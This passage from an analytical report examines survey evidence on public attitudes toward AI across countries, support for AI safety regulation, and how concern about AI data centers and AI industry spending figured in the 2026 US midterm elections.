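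India is the most puzzling case, with some of the highest fear in Dong and colleagues' study but some of the lowest concern in Pew's. Dong and colleagues used an online panel and asked about AI replacing people in sensitive jobs, while Pew interviewed Indians face to face about AI in daily life. Indians may be comfortable using AI on their phones but not having it decide court cases. The United States ranked high and Japan ranked low in both studies, which makes those two results more convincing.

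### How Germans and Chinese people rated the same scenarios

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* tests whether people in two countries see different risks and benefits in AI or weigh them differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate scenarios from the list of 71 used in their larger German survey. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants saw less risk on average than the German participants (3.5 versus 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 versus 7.1). They also gave AI a much higher overall value (19.7 versus −11.9).

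Leaving out a small term that was not statistically significant, the equations that best predict the value of a scenario are:

- Germany: value = −10.3 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit
- China: value = 10.3 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

Suppose people in Germany and China rate the risk of an AI system that schedules hospital operations at 40 and its benefit at 50. The German equation gives −10.3 − 13.5 + 35.8 = 12.0, and the Chinese one gives 10.3 − 18.5 + 24.2 = 16.0. If they rate the benefit at 80 instead, the German value becomes 33.4 and the Chinese value 30.5. Germans would value the system more in this case because their equation gives more weight to benefits.

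Brauner and colleagues conclude that the Chinese participants balanced risk and benefit more evenly, but the evidence that the two groups weighted them differently is weak. If the two samples are independent, the risk weights differ by 0.13, with a margin of error of about 0.24, and the benefit weights differ by 0.23, with a margin of about 0.25. Only the constants (−10.3 and 10.3) differ by clearly more than chance would produce, and a constant doesn't explain why one group is more positive.

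The larger German survey produced a risk weight of −0.504, slightly stronger than the Chinese one. Its equation gives the hospital system a value of 16.7, almost the same as the Chinese result. Using the Chinese participants' average ratings of risk and benefit, the equation predicts a value of 14.9, far above the −19.7 that Germans in the larger survey gave. Like German experts and the German public, the two countries therefore seem to differ mainly in how much risk and benefit people see.

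The weights also describe scenarios rather than people, so they don't show how individuals form their opinions. When Brauner and colleagues compared people, the correlation between benefit and value was 0.73 in both countries.

Neither sample represents its country, because the researchers recruited through friends, colleagues and family, and most participants were young and highly educated. Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so each scenario's average is based on ratings from about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese people. The two groups also had nearly identical scores on a standard scale of positive attitudes to AI, which is hard to reconcile with a large cultural difference in how people feel about it.

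### Whether answers from authoritarian countries are comparable

People who fear punishment may hide their opinions from pollsters. This should affect answers about whether the government can regulate AI more than answers about whether a robot would make a good care worker. The low fear of AI that Dong and colleagues found in China is therefore easier to believe than a finding of high trust in the Chinese government would be.

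Some evidence suggests that Chinese participants answer questions about AI candidly. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, they gave AI that supervises their private lives a value of −25, one of their lowest ratings, although surveillance is a sensitive subject in China. Dong and colleagues also asked people how afraid others in their country were. People who hide their own fear might attribute it to others, but overestimates of other people's fear were less common in China than in any other country surveyed. Very cautious participants might have played down both their own fear and other people's.

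Honest answers can still reflect political control. If state media mostly report AI's benefits, people may sincerely believe that it is safe. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Chinese people's media use was related to the benefits they saw in AI but not to the risks. Optimism formed this way might not last if people heard about failures that the news had left out.

A list experiment can measure how many people hide a sensitive opinion. Researchers give a random half of participants four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that the government will misuse AI." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20% agree when asked directly, roughly 30% of people are hiding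 their worry.

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, even when they answer honestly. To correct for this, researchers can ask everyone to rate how worried the same fictional person is. If Germans rate that person's worry at 7 and Japanese people rate it at 5, a Japanese person who rates their own worry at 5 may be as worried as a German who rates theirs at 7.

### What could separate the remaining explanations

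Democracy still has an effect after the most demanding controls, but the effect is small and limited to acceptance and perceived trustworthiness. The evidence for income is weaker. The difference between emerging and advanced economies shrank by 35 to 40% when Kiss and Rosa-García added democracy to their model, and became small or statistically insignificant when they also added demographics and AI literacy. Different expectations of AI fit the German and Chinese results best, but they do not explain why people in one country expect more good from AI than people in another.

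In many countries, as in the United States, researchers could use changes of government to test whether trust affects concern about AI, because income and culture barely change in the months around an election. If trust lowers concern, concern should fall among people whose party has just won and rise among those whose party has lost.

An experiment could test the two explanations for the effect of democracy. Participants would read about either an official or an AI system refusing a small business a permit, with or without giving a reason. If people in less democratic countries have become used to unexplained decisions, they should object less when no reason is given, whether an official or an AI system made the decision. If they are tired of corrupt officials, they should prefer the AI system, especially where bribery is common, but still want to know the reason for the refusal.

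## Whether the public wants strict AI safety rules

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet safety standards, even if this slows the technology down. Pollsters rarely mention other possible drawbacks of strict rules, such as higher prices, later medical treatments or a Chinese lead in AI, so it is less clear how much of this support would last through a political fight over a real law.

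### A choice between safety and innovation in seven countries

The best international evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries through online panels in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above "somewhat agree".

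Agreeing with that statement commits people to very little, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment. The invented proposals for regulating AI varied in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

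Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7.

The main results are marginal means, which measure how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over the proposals' other features. The marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 points. Government rules beat rules by technology firms by 3 points, and international rules beat national ones, also by 3.

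A marginal mean of 56% does not mean that 56% of people prefer safety. In many pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice, and these pairs pull both marginal means towards 50%. There were eight possible proposals, and each could face any of the other seven, four of which had the opposite purpose. When a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, it therefore won

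50% + (gap ÷ 2) × (7 ÷ 4)

of the time. For a gap of 12.5 points, the unrounded figure, that is 61%. Safety won about three in five direct contests, which is a clear preference but not an overwhelming one. People also chose whichever proposal was listed first 56% of the time. Random assignment keeps this habit from biasing the results, but it suggests that many people chose without feeling strongly.

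The table shows average agreement that AI requires regulation and the gaps between marginal means in each country.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 points | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
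| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 5.59 | 1 | 10 | −4 |

By the same formula, safety won 69% of direct contests in the United Kingdom and 65% in the United States, but only 51% in China. The safety gaps in India and China were too small to distinguish from chance, though the Indian estimate is imprecise and the true gap there could be as large as 6 points.

Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but had the weakest preference for safety. They cared more about whether the government would write the rules. People who agree that AI needs regulation are therefore not necessarily demanding safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with large AI sectors and less developed economies may put more weight on growth.

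The preference for safety was similar whether the rules covered the workplace, policing or warfare, at 12 to 14 points. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare (5 points) than for the workplace or policing (2 points each).

### American polls in autumn 2026

In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI development, while 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, also reports that 81% put safety before innovation. Earlier that month, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow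 AI development but not stop it.

In the AP-NORC poll from the same week as Quinnipiac's, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed on China and the environment.

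Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. Majorities of frequent AI users (62%) and people who said they love AI (57%) also wanted more regulation.

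Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Fox News has found similar attitudes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Both polls came before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in did not create this support. Navigator's figure had risen by 6 points since December 2025, so the break-in may have strengthened it.

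These results are unusually consistent for a subject on which small changes in a question's wording often change the answers. They are good evidence that most Americans would prefer stricter rules than the current ones, if they didn't have to give up anything they value.

### Whether support comes from fear or from a belief that the rules are weak

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. Left-right ideology made little difference. These comparisons pool all seven countries, and Chinese participants were the most optimistic about AI and had the weakest preference for safety, so some of the apparent effect of perceived risk may be a difference between countries.

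The same problem affects a comparison by social position. Managers and professionals with high incomes and degrees had a safety gap 8.5 points smaller than people with none of these advantages. India and China had the largest shares of high earners and degree holders, which could explain part of that difference. If the rest is real, the people with the most influence over policy are the least inclined to put safety first.

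Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, investigated whether people want rules because they fear AI or because they think current rules are too weak. They used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. They used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect survey questions. The chance of each answer depends on the answers to the questions whose arrows point directly at it. The researchers used an algorithm to search for the arrows that best fit the data, within limits they set. For example, opinions about AI could not influence a person's age or voting intention.

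In the resulting network, fear that AI will become uncontrollable influenced people's opinions of the EU rules, which in turn influenced their support for legal requirements for AI. No arrow ran directly from fear to support. Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the rules explained 32.9% of the variance in support, while fear explained 0.4%. They conclude that support depends strongly on whether people find existing policy adequate.

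The percentages behind this result suggest a narrower conclusion.

| Opinion of the EU rules | Share of people | Wanted legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

People who thought the rules were too weak were hardly more likely to want legal requirements than people who found them appropriate. Most of the effect comes from the 11% who found the rules too strict. The effect is also smaller than the published figure of 32.9% would imply. A yes-or-no question with 90% support has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and differences between the four groups in the table account for only 0.004, or about 4%, of that variance. The published figure is probably a share of only the variation that the network can predict, not of all the variation in people's answers.

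People who feared AI more were more likely to want stricter rules. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% said the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. When 90% of people already want legal requirements, fear can add little to that figure, but it can still change which requirements they want. The results from the seven countries fit this reading. Perceived risk correlated only weakly (0.11) with agreement that AI requires regulation, but people who saw more risk had a considerably stronger preference for safety.

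The German evidence is limited because about 77% of participants had not heard of the EU rules, so many judged them on very little information. Opinions of the rules could also influence fear, rather than the other way around, since people who think the rules are weak have a reason to fear losing control of AI.

### What the questions leave out

Quinnipiac did mention a downside in its question on safety standards, which was slower AI development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so the 86% shows that people would accept a delay that most of them want anyway.

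The seven-country experiment did not describe any downside of choosing safety over innovation, such as what less innovation might mean for people's income or health. The ratings also suggest that people did not feel strongly about the choice. A safety purpose raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.22 points. Adding up the estimated effects gives 4.8 for the most popular combination (safety, government, international) and 4.5 for the least popular (innovation, firms, national), which Lundgren and Tallberg say resembles the current American approach. Both ratings are between "neither support nor oppose" and "somewhat support".

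Other drawbacks, such as delays to medical tools, could matter more. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, half chose its effects on health and science, such as new treatments. Dana, the invented nurse who strongly supports safety tests, might object if the tests kept an early-detection tool for sepsis out of her hospital for two years.

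No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the price of AI rules, the length of a delay or the risk of a Chinese lead and then measured how far support falls. Researchers could do this by adding a fourth feature to the conjoint experiment, such as a yearly cost to each household. The most that people would pay for a safety purpose is then

safety gap ÷ points lost per dollar

The safety gap in the United States was 17 points. If each extra $100 a year made people 5 points less likely to choose a proposal, safety would be worth $340 a year to a typical household (17 points ÷ 0.05 points per dollar). This figure is best treated as an upper limit, because nobody in the experiment would actually have to pay.

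Most respondents had also not heard the arguments opponents of a law would make. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a favorable account of AI lowered support for regulation, but the statements in TechNet's poll on a national AI law changed its result by only 4 points. A lobbying campaign might change opinion more than that, because it can last for months and people may want to seem consistent within one survey.

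### Competition with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that the rules would let China take the lead in AI. Most Americans care about this. Gallup found that 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Even in a poll by TechNet, which supports lighter rules, a smaller share, 69%, said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning.

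In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported safety standards that slow AI down and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least 55% (86 + 69 − 100) must have held both views. As Claims Journal points out, the poll does not show which of the two they would give up.

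A few polls have asked people to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the United States ahead. Tom Swartz of the polling company Change Research describes one in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In that April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said it could cost the United States its lead. An older poll reported by TIME also found most voters skeptical of racing China without rules at home. Fox News' finding that 8 in 10 favored a careful approach is weaker evidence on this point because the careful option, as reported, did not say that the United States might fall behind.

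The best evidence that the prospect of a Chinese lead in AI can soften public support for restrictions comes from an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. More Americans thought a Chinese lead was a greater danger than rapid AI development at home than thought the opposite. The project itself concluded that the prospect can have this effect, although only a minority wanted rapid development.

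The force of the argument that strict safety rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI may depend on who people think is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were more likely to say that China leads in AI than that the United States does. Some people who think China leads may see no lead to lose, while others may be more anxious to catch up. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of participants that the United States is ahead and then asking everyone about the same safety law.

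### Whom people trust to make and enforce the rules

Distrust of AI companies gives people a reason to want compulsory rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

But many Americans also doubt that the government could regulate AI properly. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in its ability to do so. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. 23% said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would and 39% said neither.

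This distrust does not seem to turn people against regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and agreement that AI requires regulation. Trust mattered more when people chose who should write the rules. Those who trusted government had a stronger preference for it over technology firms. Americans hardly distinguished between the two, choosing government rules in only about 52% of direct comparisons. Someone who wants AI regulated could therefore oppose a bill because of the agency it puts in charge.

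Americans trust independent experts more than a federal agency or AI companies to regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked them to choose the three bodies they most trusted to do so, 48% chose experts outside government and industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The word "independent" may therefore have contributed to the 86% support for safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. Independent experts can write standards but can't fine companies that ignore those standards, so a compulsory system would still need enforcement by the government, which many voters distrust.

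### Which measures keep their support

Mandatory safety standards have the firmest support. A large majority still favors them when pollsters mention slower development, and majorities in both parties support similar measures, such as government review of advanced models before release. The standards also don't require people to give up AI or its benefits.

Support for a pause is weaker than some polls suggest. In Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey by a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third must therefore have supported both, although a company cannot do both at once. When Quinnipiac made people choose one option a year later, only 30% wanted to stop until safety can be evaluated.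 The questions differed, but many people who support a pause would apparently accept slower development instead.

Americans support international rules as much as national ones. A treaty that also applied to China would weaken the argument that safety rules put the United States behind. However, Chinese participants preferred national rules by 4 points, and it is unclear whether Americans would trust China to comply.

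Most voters still seem to support stricter rules when they consider that China might take the lead in AI, but that conclusion is based on a few polls and no experiments. There is even less evidence about support for rules that would raise household bills or delay a medical treatment, so a legislator who promised such a rule based on the 86% figure would be guessing that voters support it.

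## Whether concern about AI changes how people vote

Most Americans support stricter AI rules, but politicians can ignore that support if it doesn't affect elections. Concern about AI changes a vote only if the candidates disagree about AI, the voter knows it, and the issue outweighs everything else the voter cares about. The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first national test of how often that happens.

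### Why supporting a popular rule can lose an election

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, evenly split between two candidates. Of these, 800 favor mandatory AI safety tests, 100 oppose them and 100 have no opinion. Only 8 of the 800 in favor (1%) would switch candidates over the tests, but 20 of the 100 opposed (20%) would, perhaps because they work for AI companies.

One candidate promises the tests and the other rejects them. About half of the voters willing to switch candidates over the tests already plan to vote for the one they agree with, so the candidate who promises the tests gains 4 votes and loses 10. That candidate loses the election 494 to 506, despite holding the popular position.

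In general, supporting a rule changes a candidate's total by

(F × f − O × o) ÷ 2

votes, where F and O are the numbers of people for and against the rule, and f and o are the shares of each group who would switch over it. In this district, the promise would start to win votes if more than 2.5% of supporters would switch. A candidate therefore needs to know whether f is above or below 2.5%, which a poll showing 80% support does not reveal. Dana, the invented nurse, strongly supports safety tests but votes on other issues, so she would be among the 792 supporters who don't switch.

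### How AI ranked among voters' issues

Few voters consider AI their most important issue. Just before the summer of 2026, Jain found that 6% ranked it among their top two. In an October NBC News poll, 3% said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that this was still a large change from 2024, when practically nobody would have given that answer.

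There is less evidence about 2025. Data centers came up in several state elections that November, but Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with them in mind.

Opinion about data centers changed unusually fast. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that voter support for building them nationwide fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 42% and then 53%. Mentioning AI made little difference in the April survey. Support was 35% when the question said that data centers power AI and 37% when it said only that they store and process data. This gives no sign that the word "AI" itself causes the hostility, though many people probably already knew about the connection.

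### What voters told exit pollsters

Estimates of how many people voted with AI in mind range from 3% to 57%, depending on the question. The table combines the NBC poll with surveys that Lundry (2026) collected in *Data Center Doldrums*. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, which questioned 1,952 registered voters on October 29.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
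|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| TrueDot, asked in two steps | Data centers influenced their vote | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
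| NBC poll, October | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |

The two TrueDot figures come from an experiment. A random half of the sample said how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. The other half first said whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. Giving people an easy way to say "not at all" lowered the figure from 57% to 33%. NBC's 56% may be too high for the same reason.

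Other issues also scored much higher on NBC's question. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. NBC asked about AI and data centers together, so a voter afraid of losing a job to AI and a voter annoyed by noise from a nearby data center could both have called the issue crucial. The 56% therefore shows very little about demand for AI safety rules.

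Even 3% of voters could decide a close race. If they all voted for the candidate who opposed data centers, and half of them would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin would change by 3 points. The change would be smaller if most of them already planned to vote for that candidate.

According to Lundry, CBS News found that 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed a local data center. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents voted for Democrats, but Republican opponents still mostly voted Republican, so party loyalty usually mattered more to them than their opposition to data centers.

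### Local votes on data centers

By Lundry's count, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 wins for restrictions out of 41 in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

Support for restrictions was highest when the measure asked about data centers most directly.

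| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Complete bans | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary bans | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure that never mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required developers seeking certain tax breaks to provide a financial guarantee. It passed with 87% of the vote. The only defeat for restrictions was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a proposal to require a public hearing and an outside review before large industrial projects could be approved.

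These places are not representative of the country. Well under 1% of the people who voted nationally took part, and a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to put four rezonings to a vote, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

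A local measure also makes it easier for voters to act on their concern than other elections do. It covers one issue, so nobody has to give up a preferred party or candidate to vote against a data center. Proximity matters too. Stockton University found New Jersey voters evenly split, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. AI safety rules don't involve a nearby building for voters to oppose.

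### Races in which candidates ran against data centers

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won races in states that Republicans usually win. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham, whom Andrews' ads called "Data Center Darline". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) attributes a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district to the issue.

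Democrats also won many races in which data centers were less prominent, so a list of winners can't show that the issue helped them. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Democrats may also have used these ads mainly in difficult districts, where they would have done worse with any message.

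Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. The article doesn't report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, so we can't tell from this count whether boosters were more likely to lose.

Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes the best available evidence, an analysis of 1,540 counties in 16 states by Humans First, a conservative AI safety group. Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern appeared in 25 of 27 races for governor or senator. Among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points, those with proposed projects shifted 1.1 points further, after the group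 accounted for past voting, population, race and whether the county was rural.

In the analysis, Republican vote totals also fell by an extra 1.1% in strongly Republican counties with data centers, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home instead of switching parties. But in a county that Trump won by 60% to 40%, losing 1.1% of Republican votes would change the margin by only about half a point. The raw gap in these counties was 2.1 points, so the rest must have come from statistically insignificant changes in Democratic votes or from differences between the two sets of counties.

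Humans First says that its results show an association and do not prove that data centers caused the shift. Even if they did, an effect of this size would probably not have changed the result in Ohio. If every Ohio voter had lived in a county with a data center, and the whole 2.2 points had come out of Brown's margin, Brown would still have won by nearly 3 points. But the comparison would miss any anger about data centers that was equally strong in counties with and without them, such as anger about electricity bills.

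### What the AI groups spent and whom they supported

Companies and investors with a stake in AI rules spent $79 million through super PACs on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The $79 million is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on congressional races, according to *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026). It is also a little over half of the $140 million that Newsweek says Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent on ads against data centers.

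Most of the AI money came from two opposing networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending in New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

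*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

The AI groups spent more than a quarter of their combined money on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. The groups spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting an opponent of safety rules into the seat.

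The networks changed tactics after the primaries, where they had spent $50.7 million, mostly on competitive races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future was mostly supporting candidates in safe seats. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that television and online ads from both networks largely avoided the subject of AI. Other groups, including the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, did attack candidates over their positions on AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

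### Whether AI money hurt the candidates it supported

Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Graham, who had received $4.8 million in support from Leading the Future's super PACs. If voters had been punishing candidates for ties to companies that oppose regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Both groups did badly, which suggests that party mattered more. Voters may also not have known which network had paid for the ads, since the ads rarely mentioned AI.

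The most complete count, in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines AI groups with the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. Their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Most of the money in those races must have come from crypto, because the AI groups had spent so little on competitive races.

Whether three wins out of twelve is worse than chance depends on which party the groups supported. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country was just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. A Republican in a race that looked even should therefore have expected to lose by four points. Assuming that results in individual races vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 points, the Republican would win 21% of the time.

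Of twelve Republicans in such races, an average of 2.5 would win, which is almost exactly the groups' actual record. Of six Republicans and six Democrats, an average of six would win, and three or fewer wins would be rare. Across all races this cycle, groups that favor faster AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). If the groups' candidates in close races were mainly Republicans, the national swing explains most of the losses, even if voters did not penalize candidates for AI money.

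Primaries avoid this problem because both candidates belong to the same party. White found in *Election results* that groups spending crypto and AI money got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. That rate overstates their influence, since groups can raise it by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side.

### Three readings of the election

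Advocates and journalists drew three different conclusions from the same election results. The first is that people voted against AI and the companies behind it. The president of EPIC, a privacy group, called the election a resounding victory, and Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents the election as a revolt against "tech oligarchs". The advocacy group Climate Power published a poll in which voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). Reason also concluded that voters had punished Trump's party over data centers, even though it favors them.

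The second reading is that people voted on prices and blamed data centers, among other things, for raising them. Lundry calls the vote "an affordability election". In the TrueDot survey, 23% said their main worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, compared with 15% who said it was harms from AI. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that data centers were an example of both because their builders received tax breaks while voters' bills rose.

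Electricity prices may matter less than this suggests. Researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute found that expected effects on the community's quality of life shaped people's views of data centers nearly three times as much as any other influence they compared, including electricity prices. People may mention bills because bills are easier to describe than a general feeling that their town is getting worse.

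The third reading is that 2026 was a Democratic year in which AI changed little. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, reports that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue. The party's 21-point advantage on data centers is therefore weak evidence that the issue won votes, unless it was larger than the party's advantage on other issues. Within two days of the election, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. *Election Night 2026* (The Bench, 2026), a memo from a group that recruits Democratic candidates, counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in congressional seats that Trump had carried by at least 10 points, and gave much of the credit to the quality of the group's own candidates.

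This third reading explains the most, because the Democratic gains were much wider than any measured effect of data centers. Prices probably explain the next most. There is the least evidence for a vote against AI itself, mainly because pollsters asked about data centers far more often than about jobs, safety or the power of AI companies. The AI industry benefits if people think the issue was minor, and OpenAI paid for the survey that produced one of the two 3% figures. But the other came from NBC, so OpenAI's sponsorship probably doesn't explain the result.

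### What evidence would separate them

Counties that attract data centers differ from other counties in land prices, power lines and growth rates, which may also affect how people vote. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the places a developer chose with the runners-up on its shortlist. The estimated effect of a data center would be the change in the vote between 2022 and 2026 in the chosen places, minus the change in the runners-up. Using precincts instead of counties would also show whether the effect fades with distance from the data center.

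If electricity prices mattered most, the vote should have shifted more wherever bills rose quickly, whether or not a data center was nearby. Researchers can test this by comparing neighbors on opposite sides of a utility's service boundary, who can pay different rates but see the same campaign ads.

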